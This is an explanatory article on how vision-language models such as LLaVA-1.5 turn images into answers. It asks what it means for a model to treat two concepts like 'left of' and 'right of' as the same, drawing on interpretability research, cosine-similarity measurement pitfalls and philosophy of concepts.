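# Internal representations and behavioural concept distinctions in vision-language models

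## How does a vision-language model turn a picture into an answer?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and some text and produces text in reply, such as a caption for a photograph or an answer to a question about a chart. It usually starts by running the image through an image encoder, a network that turns pixels into vectors (lists of numbers). One of these vectors serves as a summary of the whole image. Two photographs of the same tabletop might differ only in whether a mug stands to the left or right of a plate. *On Erroneous Agreements of CLIP Image Embeddings* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) reports that one encoder produces nearly identical summary vectors for pairs of photographs like these, yet LLaVA-1.5, an open model that contains this encoder, can distinguish them.

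Understanding either fact requires knowing how the model gets from the photograph to the word. LLaVA-1.5 is a convenient example because its design is simple and researchers still run many of their experiments on it, although it dates from 2023 and newer models are far more capable. It has three parts: an image encoder, a connector and a language model. *LRCP* (2026) describes most current systems as having the same layout.

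### From pixels to tokens

The encoder in LLaVA-1.5 is a Vision Transformer, the design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). A transformer works on a sequence of vectors, one for each token. In text a token is a word or a piece of one. To get a sequence out of a picture, the encoder cuts the picture into square patches. An image of H by W pixels, with patches P pixels on a side, gives

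N = HW / P²

patches. LLaVA-1.5 uses images of 336 by 336 pixels and patches of 14 by 14, so N is 24 × 24 = 576. Each patch holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 colour values, which a learned matrix converts into a vector of 1,024 numbers.

The encoder then adds a position embedding to each patch vector, a learned vector that depends only on the patch's place in the sequence. Attention, the operation that moves information between tokens, does not track order by itself, so without position embeddings a picture and a shuffled copy of its patches would yield the same summary. Before training, these embeddings contain no information about the two-dimensional layout, so the network has to learn from data, for example, that patch 25 lies directly below patch 1.

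The encoder adds one extra vector, called the summary token or [CLS], to the front of the sequence. This token corresponds to no patch and starts out the same for every image. The encoder uses its final value as the single vector for the whole picture.

All 577 vectors then pass through 24 layers, each of which makes two updates. In the first, self-attention, every token receives a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens. In the second, a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each token separately. Leaving out a normalisation step, the two updates for a token's vector z are:

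z′ = z + attention(z, all tokens)

z″ = z′ + MLP(z′)

The image encoder outputs one summary token and 576 patch tokens. Each patch token still corresponds to a place in the grid, but after 24 rounds of mixing it may also carry context from elsewhere in the image. *ConvCue* (2026) describes visual tokens in general the same way. For example, the token over the mug's handle could contain information about the plate.

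### Into the language model

The encoder's vectors have the wrong width for the language model and were trained for a different purpose, so a connector converts them into vectors of the same width as those that stand for words. In the original LLaVA, the connector was a single learned matrix W. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) gives the conversion as H = WZ, where Z is the image features and H is the vectors that the language model receives. LLaVA-1.5 replaced the matrix with a two-layer MLP, and *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports that this improved multimodal performance.

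The connector in LLaVA-1.5 receives the 24 × 24 grid of patch features, but not the summary token, according to *Imp* (2024). According to the same paper, only the connector learns at first, and then the connector and the language model learn together from 665,000 examples of images with instructions and responses. The encoder stays frozen throughout, so LLaVA-1.5 uses the same image features that the encoder produced before it was connected to a language model.

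Other models differ from this design in ways that affect where two pictures become hard to tell apart. Gemma 3, from Google, starts with 4,096 patch vectors and averages them down to 256 before a linear projection, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Each visual token therefore combines sixteen patches, and the averaging can erase differences between neighbouring ones. The Qwen3-VL models, from Alibaba, use a learned merger that compresses each 2 × 2 block of features into one token. They also inject features from several depths of the encoder into the language model, so the image enters at more than one layer, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). *A failure of Imagination* (2026) notes that Qwen2.5-VL continues training the encoder with the rest of the model instead of freezing it.

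### The residual stream and the next word

The language model now has one sequence in front of it, with 576 image vectors followed by the tokens of a question such as "Is the mug to the left or to the right of the plate?" It has no separate machinery for the image part. The same layers process both kinds of token, and each layer adds to a token's vector instead of replacing it. In the notation of *Beyond the Vocabulary* (2026), slightly simplified, the states H of all the tokens change from layer ℓ to the next as

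H(ℓ+1) = H(ℓ) + f(H(ℓ))

where f is whatever that layer computes. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer and one token position for a given input. The language model in LLaVA-1.5 has 32 layers, by the count in *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026), so a single photograph produces 576 × 32 = 18,432 activations at the image positions alone, before counting the question or the encoder. Each is a long list. In three newer open models that Savietto, Campbell and colleagues studied in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026), the residual stream is between 3,584 and 4,096 numbers wide.

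A causal mask, described in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) for a LLaVA-type model, stops each token from drawing on later ones. Since the image comes before the question, the question's tokens can draw on the image, but the activations at the image positions are the same whatever the question is. This depends on the model's layout. T5Gemma 2, another Google model, places its visual tokens in an encoder where attention runs both ways, so the wording of a question can alter the image activations.

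The answer comes from the last position in the sequence. Call the final activation there h. The model holds a learned vector u for every token in its vocabulary, and the dot product u · h (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up) gives that token's score. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token) = exp(u · h) / sum of exp(u′ · h) over all tokens in the vocabulary

For the mug, what counts is the contest between two of these tokens. Dividing one probability by the other cancels the sum and leaves

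log [ p(left) / p(right) ] = (u_left − u_right) · h

so which of the two words is more probable depends on h only through its component along a single direction. Once the model has produced a token, it adds that token to the sequence and repeats the whole calculation for the next. The probability of a longer answer is the product of these steps.

*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) points out that because this last step is linear, information that a linear map cannot pick up at that point cannot affect the output. Earlier in the network, such information can still affect the output, because later layers can convert it into a form that a linear map can pick up. The computation that turns an internal state into an answer is called the readout, and an early state has a much longer and more flexible readout than a late one.

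### CLIP compares two vectors

The encoder inside LLaVA-1.5 comes from CLIP, a model that produces no text at all. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. The image side, in its Vision Transformer versions, delivers the summary token. The text side delivers the vector at [EOS], the token that marks the end of the caption. A linear projection takes each into a shared space, and CLIP scores the match between image vector a and text vector b by their cosine similarity:

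cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result depends only on the vectors' directions, and is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

During training, CLIP receives a batch of 32,768 images with their captions and computes the cosine between every image and every caption. The training objective raises the cosines of the true pairs and lowers those of the mismatched ones. The model multiplies the cosines by a learned factor, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100, and a softmax then turns the results into probabilities. At that cap, a caption whose cosine with an image is 0.01 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

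To test CLIP on the mug question, a researcher has to supply two complete captions, "a mug to the left of a plate" and "a mug to the right of a plate", and take the one with the higher score. CLIP computes the image vector without using the captions, then scores each caption by comparing its vector with the image vector once. LLaVA-1.5 instead runs hundreds of patch vectors and the words of the question through 32 further layers.

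Researchers in this field use cosine similarity widely, including to compare two images or two activations, but its values are easy to misread. In *What's left can't be right*, Hoehing, Rushe and Ventresque (2023) averaged CLIP's cosine similarities between photographs and several kinds of caption that named the right objects, and the averages ranged from 0.227 to 0.252. Two different photographs can score above 0.95, so a value that would be low for two images is normal for an image and a fitting caption.

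Two vectors can also have a high cosine similarity and still differ systematically. Li and colleagues give the example of (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10). Their dot product is 361 and each has a squared length of 365, so their cosine is 361/365, or about 0.989, even though the entries rise in one and fall in the other. The cosine is high because both vectors consist mostly of a shared part, (11, 11, 11).

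### Two concepts, and where to look for them

Experiments need a more definite meaning of "concept" than the ordinary one, so in practice two concepts, such as "left of" and "right of", are two sets of inputs that differ in one respect. The mug photographs follow the pattern of What'sUp, a collection of 820 pictures that Kamath, Hessel and Chang built for *What's "up" with vision-language models?* (2023). They photographed pairs of household objects from a tripod, with four arrangements per pair, and changed as little as possible apart from the placement. Text can be varied in the same way. In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, Garg and Shani (2026) changed only one relation or one colour in a description of a scene, for instance replacing "on" with "beneath".

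The two sets never differ in exactly one respect. Moving a mug, for example, also moves its shadow and changes which patches it fills. Garg and Shani found that some edited captions still contained the old colour or relation because another sentence mentioned it. Any other difference between the two sets becomes part of the "concept" that the experiment measures.

Given such sets, a researcher can look for a concept vector, a direction in activation space that stands for the concept. Savietto and colleagues apply the term to any candidate direction, however someone obtained it, and one of their recipes is short. Average the activations over many inputs that contain the concept, subtract the average over all inputs, and scale the result to length 1:

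v = (μ_concept − μ_all) / ‖μ_concept − μ_all‖

The subtraction removes what all the inputs share. In the three-number example, suppose the average over a large set of images is (11, 11, 11). Subtracting it turns the two vectors into (−1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1), and their cosine falls from 0.989 to −1. Savietto and colleagues computed their colour vectors from images of a single coloured shape and varied its position. If the red shapes had always been in the top left corner, the vector for red would also have encoded that position. Other ways to find directions include linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations, and sparse autoencoders, which learn many directions without labels.

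A direction is only one of the places where a concept might show up. The usual candidates are:

- a neuron, in the sense of a single entry in an activation
- a direction, which generally draws on many entries at once
- a token position, such as the patches over the mug, a word in the question, or the last token before the answer
- a layer, since a position that does not separate the two photographs early on may do so later
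- the whole state, meaning all the activations of a layer together or some average of them
- the output, either the words themselves or the probabilities behind them

The choice of which token's activation to read can reverse a result. Garg and Shani trained a classifier to identify the spatial relation in the original captions, then measured how often it predicted the new relation after an edit, subtracting the rate expected by chance. On the activations of CLIP's text encoder at the edited word, the score was 0.930 out of a possible 0.938. At the [EOS] token, whose activation CLIP uses to compare captions with images, it was 0.070, lower than the 0.372 scored using only a count of the words in the caption. The high score at the edited word is less surprising, because the activation at "beneath" starts out as the vector for "beneath", so a classifier can succeed there without any information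 about which object is beneath the other. When Garg and Shani swapped the two objects and kept every word, a new classifier at [EOS] distinguished the original captions from the swapped ones 57% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

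## What does it mean for a model to treat two concepts as the same?

The claim that a model treats "left of" and "right of" as the same could be about the numbers inside it, about what an outsider can work out from those numbers, about what later layers do with them, or about the answers. These need not agree. In the mug photographs the summary vectors nearly coincide, yet LLaVA-1.5 can tell the pictures apart. Each reading gives its own criterion of sameness:

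- Matching activations: at a stated layer and token position, both concepts produce the same list of numbers, exactly or within a stated tolerance.
- No recoverable difference: no classifier of a stated kind can work out from those activations which of the two concepts the input contained.
- Interchangeability: a researcher can replace the state that one concept produces with the state that the other produces, and no output changes.
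- Matching outputs: across all the relevant prompts, the model gives the same answers, or the same probabilities, for both.

If two concepts produce identical activations at some point in a model, the difference between them is not recoverable there, because no classifier can separate identical lists of numbers. The activations are also interchangeable, because swapping them changes nothing. Neither conclusion follows if the activations are only nearly identical. For example, (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10) have high cosine similarity, but a classifier can always tell them apart by checking whether the first entry is smaller than the last.

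Whether two vectors are interchangeable depends heavily on where one replaces the other. The connector in LLaVA-1.5 does not receive the summary token, so replacing the final summary vector of a mug photograph with that of an elephant photograph would not change any answer. The two vectors are interchangeable there, however different they are. In CLIP, the image affects the score only through the summary vector, so the same swap would give the mug photograph the elephant photograph's score on every caption.

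A classifier can also find a difference that the model never uses. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that reading information out of activations gives only correlational evidence, and that showing that the model uses the information requires changing the activations and observing the effect on the output. In one case they cite, erasing grammatical number from a language model's activations impaired its ability to match verbs to their subjects, which indicates that the model was using that information.

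If two concepts count as the same when a model's outputs match on all relevant prompts, the result depends on who decides which prompts are relevant. "Sofa" and "couch" may get the same answer to nearly every question about furniture, but the correct answer to "How many letters does this word have?" is four for "sofa" and five for "couch". If every prompt were relevant, hardly any two words would count as the same.

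### Information that is present but hard to use

Nearly all the information in a text input survives inside a language model. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, in a standard language model that processes text from left to right, two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token.

In their proof, Nikolaou and colleagues treat the squared distance between the two prompts' activations as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that a random draw has no chance of landing on. They rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different activations. They then show that training by gradient descent cannot move the weights onto the set where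 the distance is zero.

They also searched for counterexamples by comparing every pair among 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs in total, and found no two prompts with the same activation in any model or layer they tried. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle layer and 0.620 in the last. Their algorithm reconstructed 20-token prompts without error from the hidden states of GPT-2, a small model.

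By the standard of exact equality, a language model almost surely never treats two different texts as the same, even if they differ only by a comma. Exact equality is therefore useless as a definition of a merged concept, and a workable definition needs some tolerance for small differences or some limit on the classifiers. The theorem covers only text, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave vision transformers as an open problem. Anyone can also build an exception by hand, for instance by giving two vocabulary items the same starting vector. The theorem guarantees only that a difference exists, and that difference may be tiny or hard for a classifier to detect.

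The neuroscientist David Marr (1982) argued that a representation makes some information explicit and pushes other information into the background, where it may be hard to recover. His example is numerals. Arabic numerals make it easy to see whether a number is a power of 10 but hard to see whether it is a power of 2, while binary does the reverse. Neither system loses information, since 37 in Arabic numerals and 100101 in binary are the same number. Similarly, when a linear probe fails to find a difference between two concepts in a model's activations, this shows that the difference is not explicit in a form the probe can detect. The difference may still be present, and a more flexible classifier might find it.

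Similarity also depends on where in the model it is measured. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) compares image vectors before and after the connector of several vision-language models. It reports that nearest-neighbour rankings diverged by 40–60% between the two sides, and that the loss of patch-level detail hurt captioning. Two pictures that are close neighbours in the encoder may therefore not be close in the language model.

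### If the complete states match, the next word must match

Let H(ℓ) be the complete state at layer ℓ, across all token positions, for one input, and H′(ℓ) the same for another. Everything the model does after that layer is a fixed calculation, F, which ends in the probabilities for the next word. So if H(ℓ) = H′(ℓ), then

p = F(H(ℓ)) = F(H′(ℓ)) = p′

where p and p′ are the next-word probabilities for the two inputs. Turned around, if a model gives different probabilities for the mug on the left and the mug on the right, the two complete states must differ at every layer. Anyone who reports that a model merged two concepts internally and still answered differently must therefore mean something weaker than a complete match. The merger was partial, or it was approximate, or a difference in the prompts made up for it.

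The derivation holds only if F has no other access to the input. In the Qwen3-VL models, which inject image features at more than one layer, two states could match before an injection and differ after it. The result also covers only one word. To produce the second word, the model runs a new token through all the layers, and this token draws on activations below layer ℓ, where the two inputs may still differ. A guarantee about the whole answer requires the vectors that enter the first layer to match. Even then, the guarantee covers only the probabilities, so a system that picks words at random from them can still print different answers.

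Researchers can easily produce a partial merger by accident when they average activations across patches. Suppose a picture has two patches, and the mug's patch has the activation (1, 0) while the plate's has (0, 1). With the mug on the left, the sequence is (1, 0), (0, 1). With the mug on the right, it is (0, 1), (1, 0). The average is (0.5, 0.5) in both cases, so a researcher who compares averages finds no difference, even though the language model receives the patches separately and in order. If the model itself averages the patches, as Gemma 3 does, its later layers also receive the same input for both pictures.

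A match at one token position or in a chosen set of neurons is partial in the same way. But if two concepts match across a whole layer, later layers cannot separate them unless they receive new image features. If a researcher finds two concepts merged at layer 10 and separate at layer 20, with no new image features in between, the measurement at layer 10 must have missed a difference that was at another position or too small to detect.

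Small differences can be enough. Suppose the states for the two photographs agree everywhere except along one direction, where the mug on the left gives +0.025 and the mug on the right gives −0.025. They differ by 0.05. Suppose also that the rest of the network multiplies this component by 100 when it computes the gap between the scores, or logits, of the words "left" and "right". The gap is then +2.5 for one photograph and −2.5 for the other. With only those two words in play, the softmax reduces to

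p(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap))

which gives about 0.92 for the first photograph and 0.08 for the second. If the part that the two states share has a length of 10, their cosine is above 0.9999.

The language model in LLaVA-1.5 has 32 layers, and a component that grows by 15.5% at each layer ends up about 100 times as large, so no single weight has to be as large as 100. The growing distances in Llama-3.1-8B are consistent with this kind of growth, but they are weak evidence for it, because the closest pair at one layer need not be the closest at the next, and the distances would also grow if all the activation vectors got longer.

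Different prompts can produce different answers even when the image activations match exactly. Suppose a model like LLaVA-1.5 is given the same photograph of a shiny yellow mineral twice, first with the question "Is gold a metal?" and then with "Is pyrite a metal?" The image activations are the same both times. The answers should differ, since gold is a metal and pyrite is a sulphide mineral, but this doesn't show whether the model can tell the two apart by sight. Testing that requires keeping the prompt fixed and changing the picture.

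### Equal outputs do not fix the cosine

Two inputs that produce the same state in a model must get the same next-word probabilities, but the converse need not hold. The probabilities also don't determine how similar two states look. For example, if a model's final activations for two inputs are (10, 1) and (10, −1), their cosine similarity is 99/101, or about 0.98. A second model could divide the first entry of every final activation by 10 and multiply the first entry of every word vector by 10. These changes cancel in every dot product, so every probability stays the same, but the two activations become (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0. Judged by cosine similarity, the inputs are nearly the same in the first model and unrelated in the second, even though the two models answer every question identically.

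According to *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026), if two models of a certain family have equal output distributions, and one of them meets a condition on how varied its vectors are, their representations are equal up to an invertible linear transformation. Such a transformation can change the lengths of vectors and the angles between them, but it cannot make two different vectors equal. The outputs therefore determine whether two of these states are identical, but they do not determine the cosine between them, which is what researchers usually report.

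### What philosophers count as one concept

So far "concept" has meant a contrast between two sets of inputs. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside networks, sometimes use a stricter definition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" identifiable across contexts. This leaves open when two units count as one, a question with a long history in philosophy. In *Concepts*, Margolis and Laurence (2023) divide the main views by whether they take concepts to be mental representations, abstract objects or abilities.

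Suppose a model's activations for "left of" and "right of" have a cosine similarity above 0.9999 at some layer, yet the model has correctly answered every question anyone has tried about them. Does it have one concept or two?

If concepts are mental representations, they are items inside a thinker that combine into thoughts, much as words combine into sentences. This is the default view in cognitive science and the closest to how interpretability researchers talk. The logician Frege objected that people cannot share mental representations because each person has their own. Margolis and Laurence (2007), in *The Ontology of Concepts*, reply that two speakers can utter the same sentence although each produces a separate utterance. Sharing a concept then means having items of the same type, so the view needs a rule for when two items belong to the same type, and a single activation pattern does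 not by itself establish a single concept. A rule based on similarity of shape would make "left of" and "right of" one concept, while a rule based on what the items do would make them two.

The same article reports two other philosophers' objections to identifying concepts with representations, and both also fit vision-language models well. Georges Rey notes that the same mental image of Paris can serve for thoughts about Paris and thoughts about France. In a network, this corresponds to merged activations for distinct concepts. Christopher Peacocke notes that one concept can have different mental representations in different people, which corresponds to distinct activations for one concept.

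Peacocke prefers to treat concepts as abstract objects of the kind Frege called senses, which are ways of presenting a thing. "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" refer to the same man, but "Orwell is Orwell" is trivial, while "Orwell is Blair" may be informative. Peacocke's criterion generalises this: two concepts are distinct if swapping one for the other can turn an uninformative thought into a potentially informative one. "Left of" and "right of" hardly need this test, because they refer to different relations, and they are distinct concepts whether or not any model exists. But this doesn't establish whether a particular model treats them as the same. That would require an account of what it takes to grasp one sense and not the other, and Margolis and Laurence object that "grasping" is a metaphor that still needs explaining.

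Schroeter and Schroeter's *Concepts as shared regulative ideals* offers a version of Frege's test that relies more on the thinker's own perspective. Under their Cognitive Difference Principle, two elements of thought involve different concepts unless they seem to the thinker to be obviously about the same thing. This apparent sameness must arise without reasoning, leave no room for doubt from the thinker's perspective, and be so basic that no evidence could strengthen it. Successive thoughts about Emmanuel Macron meet this standard, but a suspicion that a childhood acquaintance called Emmanuel grew up to be Macron does not, even if it becomes a conviction. Under their Semantic Difference Principle, elements with different references also never express the same strict concept, their term for a concept that always picks out the same thing.

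The merged pair counts as two concepts under the semantic principle, provided that the model's states refer to anything. The cognitive principle is harder to apply because it concerns how things seem to a thinker. As a proxy, a researcher could test whether the model immediately applies a new fact about "Eric Blair" to "George Orwell" without being told that they are the same man. But this tests behaviour, and it is unclear how much can be inferred from it about how things seem to the model.

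Schroeter and Schroeter also contrast two explanations of what holds a person's thoughts about Macron together. On the matching model, the thoughts share a concept because the patterns of understanding behind them match. On the relational model, which they favour, a mechanism binds the thoughts together like papers in one file. Cosine similarity measures neither the match in understanding nor the binding, and two vectors could be nearly identical without being bound together.

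### Concepts as abilities

The view of concepts as abilities is the most favourable to the model, at least at first. *Metaphysics of concepts* (Bulov, 2023) describes the concept DOG as a set of abilities, such as telling dogs from other things, using the word "dog" and relating dogs to puppies and hounds, together with a managing ability that coordinates them. The physical machinery behind these abilities is only the concept's vehicle. Pyrite and gold look alike, and so do people's mental images of them, but Bulov counts PYRITE and GOLD as two concepts because people classify them differently and use the words in different contexts. By the same reasoning, "left of" and "right of" would be two concepts for the model, however similar their vectors.

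Bulov argues that having a concept takes more than giving correct answers. He imagines someone who chats fluently about tomtits and praises their black heads and yellow bands, but believes they are mammals. She uses the word well but lacks the concept, because she cannot categorise tomtits properly. By that standard, a model that passes one kind of left/right question has shown one of several abilities the concept requires. It would also need, for example, to infer that the plate is to the right of the mug when the mug is to the left of the plate.

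A more basic obstacle is that Bulov restricts abilities to autonomous agents, following the philosopher Peter van Inwagen, who classes a computer's power to perform a thousand calculations per second as a capacity rather than an ability. Taken literally, the account gives a vision-language model no concepts unless the model counts as an agent. Anyone applying the account to models has to drop this restriction or argue that models meet it.

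### Levels of description

Part of the disagreement comes from describing the system at different levels. Marr distinguishes three and illustrates them with a cash register. The first level is what the register computes, in this case addition, and why. The second is its representation and algorithm, such as decimal digits with carrying. The third is the physical device, which might be made of gears or silicon. Marr also mentions a computer built from Tinkertoys, a children's construction set, that played noughts and crosses by a more or less standard algorithm. *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, by Marr and Poggio, gives an earlier version of the scheme with four levels, which it calls "nearly independent".

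At the computational level, the merged pair clearly counts as two concepts, because the model gives different answers for the two kinds of picture. At the level of representation, the distinction exists but is barely explicit. At the level of implementation, there may be no difference of interest, since the same chips run the same operations for both pictures. These descriptions can all be true at once, which is why He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) recommend that every interpretability study state its level. In their scheme, the claim that a model can complete grammatical sentences is computational, while a claim about which neurons encode whether the subject is singular or plural belongs to implementation.

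The levels are still not fully independent. Marr calls them loosely coupled, but the equal-state derivation shows that if two complete states match exactly, their next-word probabilities must match too. If the states match only approximately, the probabilities can still differ greatly, because a large enough readout weight can turn a tiny difference into a big one.

### Two conditions for representing a concept

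After sorting the claims by level, a researcher still has to identify which part of a network, if any, represents "left of". *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) gives a testable definition, under which a part of a model represents a concept if it meets two conditions. It must coactivate, meaning that it becomes active when the input is an instance of the concept. It must also have the concept's functional role, so that removing or manipulating the part removes or changes the concept's effect on the prediction. The part can be a single variable or a combination of many, so a direction qualifies.

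In the amplification example, the direction with the values +0.025 and −0.025 represents the distinction under Freiesleben's definition, even though it makes up a tiny fraction of the activation. Its value tracks the position of the mug, and setting it to zero brings the gap between "left" and "right" to zero and both probabilities to 0.5. The large shared component is active for both photographs, and removing it doesn't change the gap. So the model distinguishes the concepts under this definition, and the high cosine comes from a component that doesn't affect the choice between them.

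In real networks, the shared part may carry the information that there is a mug, and removing it would then damage answers about both left and right. It would meet both conditions for each concept without distinguishing them. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss a further requirement that excludes this case. A feature has to be specific as well as sensitive and causally effective, so it should activate most strongly only when its own concept is present. Their example is a direction in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions and images of the Golden Gate Bridge, and only weakly to similar bridges. When researchers amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge, whatever the question.

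Freiesleben requires a functional role because coactivation alone has been an unreliable sign of representation. He reviews a well-known attempt to match units in image classifiers with human concepts. A unit counted as a match if the regions where it was active and the regions people had marked for the concept overlapped by as little as 4% of their combined area. In one classifier, up to 37 units matched "airplane". In follow-up experiments, removing units reduced performance on the affected class by only about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben takes this as evidence that the units don't represent the concepts. This evidence is not conclusive, since other units may compensate for the missing one, but it does show that a unit can track a concept without being needed for it.

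Beckmann and Queloz also argue that a model learns to distinguish inputs only if doing so improves its predictions. If they are right, a model that still treats two concepts as the same after training did not need to distinguish them to predict well during training. LLaVA-1.5's image encoder was trained on CLIP's task and then frozen, so the distinctions it makes depend on that task, not on the questions people later ask the complete model.

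### Is behaviour all that matters?

One could argue that a model distinguishes left from right if it answers every question about them correctly, whatever its internal representations are. On this view, the cosine between two activations matters only to engineers. Philosophers have made similar arguments. Michael Dummett held that mental representations cannot explain people's understanding, because the significance of the representations would also need explaining. Daniel Dennett pointed out that it can make sense to say that a chess computer thinks it should get its queen out early, although nothing in the program represents that thought.

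In *Having Concepts*, Fodor argues against the idea that having a concept consists in being able to sort things and draw inferences. One of his objections is that different concepts can apply to exactly the same things. If dogs are Granny's favourite animals, sorting dogs from other animals also sorts Granny's favourites from the others, yet DOG and GRANNY'S FAVOURITE ANIMALS are different concepts. The mug photographs raise the same problem. If the mug is to the left of the plate exactly when it is in the left half of the picture, correct answers on those photographs cannot show which of the two the model responds to. A photograph with both objects in the left half and the mug to the right of the plate could show this.

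A defender of the behavioural view can accept this and ask for tests on more photographs. The defence is strong if the tests include every possible input. The two models with cosines of 0.98 and 0 gave the same probabilities for every input, so which one was running could never affect a user. Someone who calls a pair of concepts merged based on the cosine alone therefore makes no claim about what the model will do.

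No test covers every possible input. Margolis and Laurence cite the psychologist George Miller's estimate that a person can understand 10²⁰ English sentences of 20 words, assuming only ten choices for each word. A test of a million questions would cover one in a hundred trillion of these, even if the picture never changed. Ned Block's thought experiment shows that a machine could hold a conversation by looking up each reply in a giant table, so good performance reveals little about how a system produces it. Millière and Buckner deny that language models are literally such machines, since the models produce text that was not in their training data, but add that models sometimes succeed on a benchmark and fail on trivial variations of it.

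Knowing how a model represents concepts internally can help predict where such failures will occur. Suppose two models both give a gap of +2.5 when the mug is on the left and −2.5 when it is on the right. The first multiplies a component of ±0.025 by 100, and the second multiplies a component of ±2.5 by 1. They behave identically on clean photographs, so a test on those alone could not distinguish them. If heavy image compression shifts the component by −0.03 in both models, the second model's gap for the mug on the left falls to 2.47 and its probability for "left" stays at 0.92. The first model's component falls to −0.005, its gap becomes −0.5 and its probability for "left" drops to 0.38, so it gives the wrong answer. This example assumes that compression shifts the component by the same amount in both models, which a researcher would have to check.

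Finite tests also limit what we can infer about internal representations from outputs. They can show at best that two systems behave almost alike, but the guarantee that representations match up to a linear transformation applies to exactly equal output distributions. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) concludes that for nearly equal distributions, whether the representations are similar depends critically on how one measures closeness, both of the outputs and of the representations. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* proposes comparing logits, which also reflect differences between very improbable words. Most tests of vision-language models record only whether the answer was right, which is much less information than either comparison needs.

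## How is the overlap between two concepts measured inside a model?

Suppose a researcher records a model's activations at one layer for many photographs with a mug to the left of a plate and many with the mug to the right. For simplicity, let each activation have only two entries. The average activation is (10, 0.5) for the left photographs and (10, −0.5) for the right ones, and within each group, each entry has a standard deviation of 0.1. Depending on the method used to measure it, the overlap between the two concepts ranges from almost complete to none.

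### Cosine similarity between averages

The simplest method takes the activations at one layer and token position, averages them for each concept, and computes the cosine between the two averages. For the mugs this is

(10 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.5) / (10² + 0.5²) = 99.75 / 100.25 ≈ 0.995

which looks like near-total overlap. The average over all the photographs is (10, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5), whose cosine is −1.

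The shared part is large in real models too. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, measured it in UniAR, a model that generates both text and images. In its middle layers, two random activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.75 if both came from text or both from images, and 0.65 if one came from each. They therefore subtract the overall mean before comparing averages. The difference between two averages doesn't need this correction because the mean cancels out.

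The shared part can also grow from layer to layer. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) computes an average activation for each vocabulary item in GPT-2, then the centre of these averages. The centre's distance from zero grows from 35 to 379 across the layers. A typical item lies about 0.8 times that distance from the centre in the early and middle layers, but only 0.3 times at the last layer. Suppose two items each lie r times that distance from the centre, in directions perpendicular to each other and to the centre's own direction. Their raw cosine is then 1/(1 + r²), which is 0.61 for r = 0.8 and 0.92 for r = 0.3. A researcher might take this rise to mean that the model merges the words in its last layer, even though the angle between them, measured from the centre, would be 90 degrees throughout.

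Subtracting the mean is reasonable because a constant that every input shares cannot help later layers tell the inputs apart. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out that the next layer can absorb this constant into its bias, which is a constant the layer adds. In one of the paper's tests, after 1 was added to every activation of neurons with known concepts, cosine similarity almost completely failed to match the neurons to the right concepts, while the other measures' results did not change. The paper recommends Pearson correlation, which is cosine similarity after subtracting the mean.

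Another option is to compare the raw cosine with a baseline. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) gives the example of a word whose activations in different contexts have an average cosine of 0.95. If random pairs of words average 0.99, the word's activations are less alike than those of two random words. The paper therefore subtracts the random-pair average from each score.

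If a researcher centres the averages of two equally large groups by subtracting their joint mean, the results are always exact opposites, so their cosine is −1 however close the groups are. Even (10, 0.0001) and (10, −0.0001) would give −1. The −1 for the mugs therefore shows only that the two averages differ. The centred cosine is informative only when the mean comes from a wider set of concepts, and its value then depends on that set. If photographs of many other objects bring the overall mean to (8, 0), the centred averages are (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5), and their cosine is 0.88.

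A low average cosine after centring (subtracting the mean) is weak evidence that concepts are distinct. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) groups activations into clusters and compares the cluster centres. Centring lowered their average cosine from 0.298 to −0.001 in DINOv2, an image encoder, and from 0.362 to 0.002 in a small language model. Much of this drop is automatic, because deviations from a mean cancel out. Individual pairs of centres can still be close when the average is near zero.

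Even after centring, the cosine depends mostly on the directions in which activations vary most. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026), a paper on a test for bias in word vectors, warns that this can mask meaningful differences along directions with little variance. Its remedy is whitening, which rescales the space so that every direction has the same variance. For entries that vary independently, whitening means dividing each by its standard deviation. If the standard deviations are 2 and 0.5 in the wider set of photographs, the mug vectors become (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0. The same two averages have now given cosines of 0.995, 0.88, 0 and −1, so a reported cosine means little unless the report also states which mean was subtracted and how the space was scaled.

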